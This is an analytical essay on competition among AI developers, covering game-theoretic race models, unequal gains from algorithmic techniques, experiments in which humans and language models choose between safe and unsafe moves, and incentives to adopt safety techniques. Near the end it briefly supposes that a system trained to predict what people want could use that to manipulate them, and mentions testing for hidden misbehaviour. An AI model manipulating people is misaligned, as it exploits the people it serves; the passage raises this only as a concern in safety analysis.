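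AI services are similar but not identical. Jurgan's demand equations include a number ν (nu) for how closely one product replaces another, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Solving them for two firms shows that a firm gains only if its saving is more than ν/2 times its rival's when firms choose quantities, or more than ν/(2 − ν²) times its rival's when they choose prices.

| Similarity of the products (ν) | Share needed, quantity competition | Share needed, price competition |
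|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 76% |

B's saving of 4 is 40 percent of A's saving of 10, so whether the firms compete by choosing quantities or prices, B gains if the products are only moderately similar and loses if they are close substitutes. When the products' similarity is 0.7, B gains if the firms choose quantities but loses if they choose prices. A technique that favours the leader is much less likely to harm a laggard that serves a niche, such as hospitals or speakers of one country's language, than a laggard that sells a cheaper equivalent of the leader's product.

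Jurgan, following Kreps and Scheinkman, considers quantity competition a reasonable assumption for industries where capacity limits what firms can sell. The assumption seems to suit AI developers while chips are scarce, since they must order hardware and build data centres well before they sell the output. If capacity became plentiful, the price column would probably apply better.

### Caring about a rival's gain

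B has so far cared only about its own profit. A government may also mind what its rival gains, and scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how much this impedes cooperation. Let a be what a technique is worth to one player, b what it is worth to the rival, and k the weight that the player puts on the rival's gain. The player welcomes the technique only if

$$a > kb$$

A player with k = 0 cares only about absolute gains. If two players both have k = 1, their payoffs are a − b and b − a, which add up to zero, so step 4 is true by definition. But if both have the same k below 1, their payoffs add up to (1 − k)(a + b), which is positive whenever the technique creates value overall.

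A laggard that resents its rival's gains even slightly (a small k) can oppose a technique that would raise its own profit. When the savings are 10 for A and 6 for B, A gains 208 and B gains 27, so B welcomes the technique only if its k is below 0.13. But if A already has the technique, the same resentment gives B more reason to adopt it, because adopting raises B's profit by 149 and also cuts A's by 103, which B counts as a further benefit.

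*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) tries to explain where k comes from with a simple game. Other scholars had mostly explained the concern with relative gains by assuming that states have different preferences. Powell argues that it depends on the states' situation, above all on whether a rival could use its gains against them. According to an essay on E-IR, an international-relations website, cooperation is unlikely if states would lose little by fighting and becomes feasible if they would lose enough to be deterred. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a rival will turn each unit of its gain into a unit of damage, k is 0.1.

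The same reasoning applies to companies, even without fighting. A may spend its extra profit on chips that help it take customers from B next year. B's k then measures how much B expects to lose for each unit of profit A makes today. This k should not include the sales B loses this year, because B's profit of 374 already reflects them.

The number of players may also matter. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, credits Duncan Snidal with the argument that states generally worry less about relative gains as their number grows. Suppose a deal gives developer A 3 and developer B 2, and B judges it by subtracting its rivals' average gain from its own. If A is its only rival, B ends up at −1 and refuses. If there is also a developer C, which gets nothing from the deal, the rivals' average gain is 1.5 and B comes out ahead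 by 0.5, because its lead over C outweighs its deficit to A.

Mosher objects that this conclusion depends on two implicit assumptions, both inaccurate. Another weakness of the example is that it assumes B worries about all its rivals equally. If B is a government that worries about only one adversary, the presence of ten other countries does not lower its k.

A small k also makes little difference when players are dividing something fixed. The blog essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) uses a dispute between India and China to argue that the division of a good is ultimately relative, whatever goodwill a settlement brings. For AI developers, this applies only to how they divide a fixed prize.

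### Why the same technique is worth more to one developer

Economists use the term "complementary assets" for the things a firm needs to profit from an invention. For AI developers, the main ones are customers, computing power, data and staff.

A saving on each unit is worth more to a company that sells more units. After A saves 10 per unit and B saves 4, A sells 25.3 units and B sells 19.3. If a second technique then lowers both developers' unit costs by 1, A's profit rises by 17 and B's by 13. A developer whose assistant already comes with a popular phone or office program starts with this advantage.

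Computing power may matter more, because some techniques work better at larger scale. The best evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier analysis had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions responsible.

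Gundlach and colleagues measure a method's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain. A new method that needs one tenth of the computing power to match an old method's performance has a gain of 10. They let this gain vary with the amount of computing power, whereas most researchers had treated it as a single number for each invention. They first removed individual features from a small model, such as its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training), and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most features had a gain of less than 2. All the improvements together had a gain of 7.9 over the older design, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

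They then trained models of different sizes to compare the LSTM, a type of neural network that was standard for language before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A developer able to reach the higher level got nearly four times the benefit from the same invention. The later improvements to the Transformer that they tested helped by about the same factor at every size.

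Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to early Transformers yielded a gain of a factor of 352, extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and training data, adds a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run, all the algorithmic progress of the period may have been worth a factor of only about 20, less than the gain from a decade of hardware improvements.

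They conclude that larger developers gain more from algorithms, and write of gains "in the tens of thousands" at the frontier, but their reconstruction reaches only 3,360. It also extrapolates a long way, since their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and frontier models have many thousands of times more. The result depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have scaled, which few researchers have studied. The analysis covers inventions only up to 2023, before the reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning that developers have relied on since.

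*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the general pattern with a different set of techniques. In its experiments, advances that depend on computing power did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale. The most powerful advances tended to depend on computing power. In the Cournot market, such a technique is like one that saves the leader 10 and a small developer nothing, so the small developer earns 278 whether or not it tries to adopt the technique.

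But a large difference in these factors need not hurt the laggard. Suppose a technique divides A's unit cost by 29 and B's by only 7.9. A's cost falls from 40 to about 1.4 and B's to about 5.1. B's saving is 90 percent of A's, well above the required half, and A's profit rises to about 1,163 and B's to about 925. A cost can't fall by more than 100 percent, so two very large improvements on the same starting cost save similar amounts of money.

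The comparison applies to developers that use a technique to do the same work more cheaply. If they spend the savings on more capable models, the difference between 29 and 7.9 can become a difference in quality, and B may end up with a cheap product that fewer people want. Gundlach and colleagues measured training, where developers have generally chosen to build larger models, so their factors are better evidence about quality than about the cost of serving customers.

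A lack of computing power can also stop a developer from discovering a technique. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a technique that helps only at large scale may look mediocre or even harmful in a small experiment, so a developer that can run only small experiments might discard it.

The evidence on data is less settled. In 2024, one research group claimed that its new dataset made training about 10 times more efficient, but found that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. They cite a September 2026 article by Patel and Han, who state in its title that progress in this stage of training comes mostly from data. If they are right, a published algorithm may be worth much less to a developer who lacks the data to go with it.

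A developer's staff affect how much it gains from a technique, because techniques rarely work well with the first settings tried. Researchers long believed that the optimizer SGD was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small difference between them with the right settings. Two developers can therefore get quite different results from the same paper, depending on who does the tuning.

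Some progress may favour developers that are behind. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents all algorithmic progress as an increase in "effective compute", as if better algorithms were extra chips. According to its documentation, this misses differences between small and large scales, and algorithms may lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. Such a technique helps the leader serve its existing customers more cheaply, but it may let a developer that is behind offer those capabilities for the first time.

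## How a change in the gap between developers alters speed and caution

In the Cournot market, a technique changed what developers earned but not how hard they raced or how careful they were. In practice, a developer that pulls ahead or falls behind may change its speed and its caution. These reactions can make a technique that helps developers unequally better or worse for everyone, even when the prize is fixed.

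### How hard unequal rivals try

Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100 under the ratio form. A spends x, B spends y, and each unit that A spends produces r times as much performance as a unit that B spends. Their expected payoffs are

$$U_A = 100\,\frac{rx}{rx+y} - x, \qquad U_B = 100\,\frac{y}{rx+y} - y$$

A developer should keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings. For A that point comes when 100ry/(rx + y)² = 1, and for B when 100rx/(rx + y)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, which gives

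$$x = y = 100\,\frac{r}{(1+r)^2}$$

| A's relative productivity (r) | Each developer spends | A's chance of winning | Expected payoffs, A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 / 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 / 11.1 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 / 4 | 68 |

Suppose A is twice as productive as B. If a technique doubles A's productivity, r rises from 2 to 4 and both developers cut their spending by 28 percent. If it doubles B's productivity instead, the two become equally productive and each spends 12.5 percent more. They spend more in a close race because an extra unit of spending is more likely to change the result.

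Step 4 fails here even though the prize is fixed. When A's productivity doubles, A gains 19.6 and B loses only 7.1, because together they spend 12.4 less on racing. When B catches up, B gains 13.9 and A loses 19.4. Step 3 holds exactly, since doubling both developers' productivity leaves r and both payoffs unchanged.

Progress can speed up even when spending falls. Suppose B's productivity is 1 and A's is 2, so that A's performance is 44. Doubling A's productivity raises that performance to 64, while doubling B's raises it only to 50. The technique that reduces spending therefore advances the frontier more, because A gets much more out of each unit it spends. The drop in spending offers little reassurance to someone worried about how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

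The calculation leaves out a good deal. Developers that are short of chips may already be spending all they can, in which case a change in r would alter only their odds. A leader that earns money from better models whatever its rank would cut back less than calculated. The calculation also assumes that each developer spends once, without seeing its rival's progress.

In the 1980s, economists studied races in which firms do watch each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists work by Harris and Vickers and by Fudenberg with three co-authors on how laggards become discouraged and how firms leapfrog one another. Discouragement can be far stronger in such a race than in the table. Suppose two firms want the same patent, each can finish one stage of research a month, and A has two stages left while B has three. If both keep going, A always wins and B's spending is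 wasted. B may as well quit, and then A has no reason to hurry.

A technique that lets B skip one stage restarts the race. If it lets B skip two, B takes the lead and A should quit instead. Helping the laggard can therefore start a race or end one, depending on whether the help closes the gap or reverses it.

### A lead as room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

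Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking would therefore earn the laggard slightly less than s − Δ, while letting the leader win earns it (1 − e)s. The laggard stays behind as long as

$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)\,s, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

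The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the laggard, so it sets its safety level, s, to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), or to full safety if its lead is at least e. Teams that are level therefore take no precautions. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.3 cuts that chance to 40 percent, and a lead of 0.5 cuts it to zero.

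The payoffs are far from zero-sum. When the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.3, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the laggard's rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The laggard gains from falling further behind because it becomes more likely to survive the leader's victory. It gains nothing only when e = 1.

"Equal" help is ambiguous here too. A technique that adds the same amount to both developers' capabilities doesn't change the gap Δ or the risk, but one that doubles both capabilities also doubles Δ, which makes the AI safer.

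All this depends on teams deciding once and for all, which is how Fudenberg and Koh describe the model. The laggard cannot wait and learn, and the leader cannot slow down to see whether the laggard will slow down too.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that each want to be the first to successfully use a risky technology, such as a new autonomous weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. Deployment may win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster for both states. The most advanced version a state can build is the most likely to win but also the riskiest, while a version one level below its knowledge is safer. Once a state reaches level 3, nothing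 can go wrong.

Winning pays 0, losing pays −e and a disaster pays −1. These are Armstrong's payoffs with 1 subtracted from each.

A one-period version shows what tempts a laggard. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability δ, and otherwise loses as before. Deploying replaces a certain −e with −δ − (1 − w − δ)e, which is an improvement if

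$$e\,(w+\delta) > \delta$$

With a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster, the laggard gambles if its enmity is above 0.25. If a poor weapon cuts its chance of winning to 2 percent, it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.83.

The condition in the full model also turns on enmity multiplied by the chance that a deployment of the weaker technology ends the race, whether by victory or by disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare a race that starts with one state ahead (a gap) with a race in which the laggard has caught up (a tie):

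- When the product is high, the gap is more dangerous. The laggard deploys the best version it has, at full risk. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally strong that it understands better.
- When the product is moderate, the tie is more dangerous. The laggard waits while it is behind, and both states deploy cautious versions once they are level.
- When the product is low enough, neither state deploys until the technology is safe.

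They prove this for a limited range of cases, and their numerical checks suggest it holds more widely. When the model has more than one equilibrium, they use the one with the lowest risk, so the results describe states that coordinate well. With three states, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader.

A leaked technique can affect whether a lagging developer gives up or takes reckless risks to catch up. A hostile state that had given up can start taking such risks if it steals a design that makes its weapon more likely to work but learns little about how the weapon fails. If it also learns how the weapon fails, it may become more careful. Greater enmity, by contrast, never lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues give the example that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might.

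They suggest that in a dangerous race with a capable laggard, other countries could in principle help the laggard catch up or help the leader get too far ahead to be caught, but that reducing the enmity between the two may work better than either.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, states learn at a fixed rate and lose nothing by making an effort, so the model can't represent the discouragement shown in the contest table. They expect that if laggards could give up, effort and corner-cutting would both peak around the point where a race stops being competitive.

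### Small and large advantages

Jensen and colleagues combine the two choices, letting developers decide both how much to spend and how to divide it. A developer turns computing power into performance according to

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}$$

where X_p is the computing power it uses for performance and B is its productivity. Putting this into their formula for safety, which gives the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, yields

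$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\, X_s^{\alpha}\, X_p^{-\theta\beta}$$

If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance, its safety odds are multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ, where θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 and fall by 29 percent when θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues accordingly find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β and safer if it is smaller.

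Unequal help is more complicated. Let q be a developer's chance of winning, σ the chance that nobody causes a disaster, f the chance that its own system causes one, and d the cost of a disaster to it. When every developer can cause a disaster and has to pay for its computing power, its best choices satisfy

$$\text{spending on performance} = \beta\sigma\,[\,q(1-q) - \theta f (q+d)\,]$$
$$\text{spending on safety} = \alpha\sigma f\,(q+d)$$

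The term q(1 − q) equals r/(1 + r)² from the simple contest. It is largest when the race is even and shrinks as either side pulls ahead. The term q + d is what the developer stands to lose in a disaster, where q is its chance of winning the prize and d is the damage it would suffer. A developer that gains ground therefore has more to lose, while its rival has less to lose and so less reason to be cautious.

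The next table shows what happens when A's computing power becomes cheaper and B's does not. Its figures come from solving these equations with α and β set to 0.5, θ and A to 2, B to 1 and d to 0.5, values chosen only for illustration. A technique that lets A do four times as much with the same computing power has the same effect as quartering the price of that computing power.

| Price developer A pays | A's chance of winning | A avoids causing a disaster | B avoids causing a disaster | Both avoid it |
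|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as B | 50% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 83.9% |
| 1/4 of B's | 60% | 91.2% | 91.3% | 83.2% |
| 1/23 of B's | 70% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 84.2% |
| 1/270 of B's | 80% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

When A pays a quarter of the price for computing power, it builds a more capable system that is harder to make safe, and its lead is still too small for it to relax. B cuts its spending on safety by about 7 percent and maintains its spending on performance. Both become slightly more dangerous. Once A is far enough ahead, it gains little from further performance and has much to lose, so it puts its cheap computing power into safety.

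Jensen and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. A small subsidy to one developer can lower safety, but the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100 percent as that developer's price approaches zero. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the model, concludes that a small advantage can be worse for safety than an even match, because laggards may trade safety for performance to try to catch up.

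In the example, safety dips by less than one percentage point, and A's price has to fall to about 6 percent of B's before safety returns to its original level. Few techniques give one developer that large an advantage over a serious rival. According to the summary, changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably do more.

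If the help is modest, which developer to help depends mostly on θ, which measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and halve the price for one or both. When safety gets somewhat harder with performance, it is best to help the more productive developer, because a longer lead reduces the pressure on it. When safety gets much harder, it is best to help neither. When there is little or no trade-off and every developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the less productive one, because a wide gap would push it to cut corners.

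Helping the more careful developer is not always safer either. If its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is better. If the rival is only slightly less worried about safety, the subsidy can backfire, because the rival takes more risks to keep up than the careful developer would have taken in the same position.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer at many combinations of values but did not prove them. The developers in their model also cannot leave the race. This limitation matters most for the largest subsidies, where a real laggard might drop out.

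### Why level rivals might both slow down

A tie between developers is the worst case in Armstrong's model, but it can be the best case if they see each other's speed and respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. While the more advanced firm stays at or below this safety threshold, no disaster can happen. Once it goes above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. With A₁ and A₂ for the firms' capabilities, firm 1's profit at each moment is

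$$\pi_1 = e^{\alpha A_1 - \beta A_2}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0$$

A firm thus earns more when it advances and less when its rival does, and both earn more if they advance together.

"Racing" means going at full speed, and "pacing" means moving in step with safety. In the simplest case the risk of disaster is a constant rate λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh then find three ranges:

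1. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), two level firms will not pace forever. The extra growth from racing together is worth more to them than the safety they give up.
2. If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
3. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and universal racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader would gain by pausing for a while.

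With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two evenly matched firms each get 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing.

A firm that is slightly ahead when safety catches up with it faces a harder choice, because if it paces, its rival will draw level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader does well by pacing if the rival then paces too. If the rival never stops racing, the leader gets 0.3396 by pacing and 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it keeps the leader racing. Whether the leader lets its rival catch up therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do afterwards.

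Pacing is not possible in every situation. If both firms are already far above the safety threshold, they prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to the existing danger for too long. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, even in the cooperative equilibrium.

Pacing is also harder to sustain when a firm can race for a time before its rival finds out. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, pacing lasts only if this delay is at most 0.61 units of time. A firm that races undetected for that long gains a lead of 0.3 units of capability, which it keeps once its rival starts racing too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models could shorten the delay.

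The models reach different conclusions about ties largely because they make different assumptions about what a developer can do after it sees its rival's move. Armstrong's teams commit themselves once, so a leader with no margin has no advantage to give up for safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down, watch, and speed up again. A technique that eliminates a leader's advantage is therefore dangerous if rivals work in secret and might be less dangerous if they can check on each other. These models don't show which description fits the industry better, and they all assume that developers calculate correctly.

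### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

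Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback. The risk for a player who always chose Unsafe was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs, from the second round onward. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found practically no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). They had also expected a separate test of the players' appetite for risk to predict their choices, but it did not.

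The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. Averaged over race positions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after it chose Safe.

The finding in the title is much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, for example a drop in probability from 50 to 43 percent. Players who were behind were correspondingly more likely to choose Unsafe. The estimate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a lead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play. In the analyses that average over the previous moves, falling behind was not associated with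 more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and label them exploratory.

Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart here, because players get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe, so those in front are partly the people who were already inclined to choose it. Giving some players a random head start would separate the effect of being ahead from that inclination.

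### Language models playing the race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han were both on the team, so this was an extension by the original researchers and not an independent check. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds varied enormously between models:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
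| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but that doesn't mean it played like a person. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found humans in all eleven. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the patterns, and nearly all of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

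The models also differed in how they responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was in the lead and 33 percent when it was last. When Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, with rates of 63 percent in the lead and 50 percent in last place. Both increases were larger than the original 13-point gap between first and last place.

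The models may not have been keeping track of the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the players' positions only 22 percent of the time. The Claude and Gemini models in the table are much stronger and may well have done better, but the result is a good reason to test a model's understanding before interpreting its moves as a strategy.

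### What the games can tell us about firms

The setback in the experiments hits only the player who caused it, and only if that player wins or ties. Someone who is certain to lose can choose Unsafe without risk and collect a higher payment every round. This is nearly the opposite of the models by Armstrong, by Stafford and by Jensen and their colleagues, in which a losing developer suffers from a disaster too. Because the experiments contain a gap effect and a private risk but no hazard effect, we can't learn from them whether a laggard would endanger everyone, itself included, to catch up.

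Under the rules, Unsafe is also always 50 percent faster, and every player knows this. A company deciding whether to spend another month testing a model doesn't know how far the delay will set it back or how much danger the testing will remove, and its engineers and sales staff may disagree sharply about both. It also has far more than £2 at stake and must consider investors, lawyers and regulators. Those pressures could make it more or less careful than the players.

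The players' response to a rival's last move is the result most likely to carry over to AI companies. The effect is large, holds up across the different analyses, and fits the findings of many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. Companies can see one another's releases and often know when a rival has shortened its testing. If they respond as the players did, a technique that tempts one developer to cut corners makes its rivals more likely to do the same, regardless of who is ahead.

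## What makes a developer adopt a safety technique

A developer that neglects safety endangers its rivals. Adopting a safety technique helps protect them, but the developer usually bears the burden. As a result, it's possible that no developer will adopt a technique even when its benefit to the industry would far outweigh that burden.

### The adoption condition

A developer that considers only its own payoff adopts a safety technique if

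$$L + G + H_{\text{own}} > 0$$

L is the level effect, G is the gap effect, and H_own is the developer's own share of the hazard effect, excluding what its rivals gain.

Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize of 100, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. Each lab that adopts the technique cuts that risk by 4 percentage points but loses 5 points of its chance of winning to its rival. The technique has no level effect. (The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first.)

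| | B refuses | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 40 / 40 (total 80) | 46.2 / 37.8 (total 84) |
| **A adopts** | 37.8 / 46.2 (total 84) | 44 / 44 (total 88) |

If only A adopts the technique, the prize survives with probability 0.84 and A wins it 45 percent of the time, so A's expected payoff is 37.8 and B's is 46.2. Each lab does better by refusing whatever the other does. If the other refuses, it gets 40 by refusing and 37.8 by adopting. If the other adopts, it gets 46.2 by refusing and 44 by adopting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab gets 40 when both refuse but would get 44 if both adopted.

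Each adoption adds 4 to the total. The adopter had an even chance of winning, so its share of that gain is 2. But adopting also lowers its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. It loses 4 from the prize's original expected value, because the prize already had an 80 percent chance of surviving, and another 0.2 from the value that adoption added. The adopter ends up 2.2 worse off and its rival 6.2 better off.

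How cheap would the technique have to be? Let q be a lab's chance of winning, h the risk of disaster, d the cut in that risk and c the loss in the lab's chance of winning. Adopting pays if (1 − h + d)(q − c) is greater than (1 − h)q, which simplifies to

$$\frac{c}{q} < \frac{d}{1-h+d}$$

The right-hand side is 0.04/0.84, or 4.8 percent, so a lab with an even chance adopts the technique if it lowers that chance by less than about 2.4 points. With four equal labs, each would accept a drop of only 1.2 points, because each would keep a quarter of the benefit.

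A lab's decision to adopt a technique depends as much on how likely it thinks a disaster is as on how much adopting would reduce its chance of winning. A lab that puts the risk of disaster at 2 percent, and expects the technique to remove a fifth of it, will give up only 0.2 points of its chance of winning. At the original risk of 20 percent, a technique that lowers that chance by 5 points has to remove almost 9 points of risk before a lab adopts it for selfish reasons. The dilemma also disappears if each lab expects to lose more than 55 in a disaster, on top of the prize, or if the technique has a large enough level effect. For example, if customers paid each adopter an extra 3 for a safer product, whoever won the race, adopting alone would yield 40.8, compared with 40 if no lab adopted.

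### When the technique helps one lab more than the other

Now suppose adopting the technique raises A's chance of winning by 2 points, perhaps because A's customers value reliability, while B would still lose 5 points by adopting it. A adopts it regardless of what B does, and B still refuses. A's payoff is 0.84 × 52, or about 43.7, and B's is 0.84 × 48, or about 40.3.

Both labs gain, although A has pulled ahead and B has done nothing. This contradicts step 4 of the four-step argument. B's chance of winning has fallen by 2 percentage points, but the prize is now more likely to survive, which slightly outweighs that loss.

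B's gain has a limit. If the technique adds a points to A's chance, B is better off only if

$$0.84\,(50 - a) > 40$$

which means that a must be below about 2.4. At 5 points, A would get 46.2 and B 37.8, so B would be worse off than if nobody had invented the technique, even though the world would be safer.

The limit is lower for a laggard. B benefits only if the technique takes away less than 4.8 percent of B's original chance of winning, so if B started with a 20 percent chance, it would be worse off once A's chance rose by more than about 1 point. The limit is higher if the technique cuts the risk by more. If it removed 10 points of risk instead of 4, an evenly matched B would gain as long as A's chance rose by less than about 5.6 points.

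### Pressure from inside and outside the company

The condition treats a developer as a single calculating agent, but a company's managers, staff and investors often want different things. Suppose management will give up at most 3 percentage points of its chance of winning to keep worried engineers from resigning. If the engineers choose which techniques to adopt within that limit, they will pick the ones that remove the most risk per point lost. They can then remove more risk if a technique is improved so that it reduces the chance of winning by less, or if management raises the limit in response to evidence.

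Outside pressure is less reliable, because regulators, customers and the public may have different ideas about what is dangerous, and a company that wants to satisfy them will choose the cheapest way to do so. It might install a filter whose refusals any journalist can see and neglect a better test for hidden misbehaviour. Outside pressure works better for techniques that outsiders can check, because a company would find it harder to get away with a half-hearted version.

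*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little damage to general capabilities. Its own method adds synthetic text to a model's pretraining data and requires no new algorithm. The paper describes the method's effect on capabilities as marginal.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

Some alignment researchers hope to avoid the adoption problem altogether by finding techniques with a negative alignment tax. Their argument has four premises:

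1. Commercial and national rivalry will keep pushing developers towards more capable AI, whatever safety researchers recommend.
2. Developers adopt techniques that make their systems more capable or easier to sell.
3. Some techniques make a system both safer and more capable.
4. Researchers can find more techniques like these, including some that will work on much more powerful systems.

If all four are true, safety research can change what the whole industry does without any developer having to make a sacrifice. The level and gap effects alone would satisfy the adoption condition, so even a developer that did not care about disasters would adopt the technique.

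The main evidence for the third premise is RLHF, which came out of safety research and spread because it made chatbots better products. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier work in which RLHF lowered the test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

Critics reply that a model without RLHF is the wrong comparison. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a pre-trained model's score minus its score after safety training. A pre-trained model has only learned to continue text and often ignores instructions, so nearly any training that teaches it to follow them can produce a negative tax. Suppose a pre-trained model solves 40 tasks out of 100, a model trained to be helpful and harmless solves 70, and a model trained only to be helpful solves 72. The tax is −30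 tasks compared with the pre-trained model and +2 compared with the helpful-only model. A developer deciding what to release could choose the helpful-only model, so the second figure is the relevant one for adoption.

Defenders of the argument can answer that separating the two kinds of training takes work. Raters tend to favour inoffensive answers without being told to, so the version of RLHF that takes the least work may also be the safer one. Defenders also hope to find safety properties that developers cannot separate from capability. One proposal is to build systems that give weight to other people's interests, on the theory that negotiation and teamwork require this anyway. But those skills mainly require predicting what other people want, and a system can use such predictions to manipulate people as well as help them.

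A second objection is that the developer might gain more by spending the money on something else. If a million dollars spent on a safety technique raises a model's score by 2 points, and the same million spent on chips raises it by 3, the technique carries a tax of 1 point even though the score went up. Whether safety techniques are ever the best buy is an empirical question that depends partly on who pays for the research. Suppose a charity funded the research, which made up $900,000 of the million. The developer would then pay only $100,000 for the 2 points. Spending that $100,000 on chips would raise the score by just 0.3 points at the same rate as before, so the tax would become negative.

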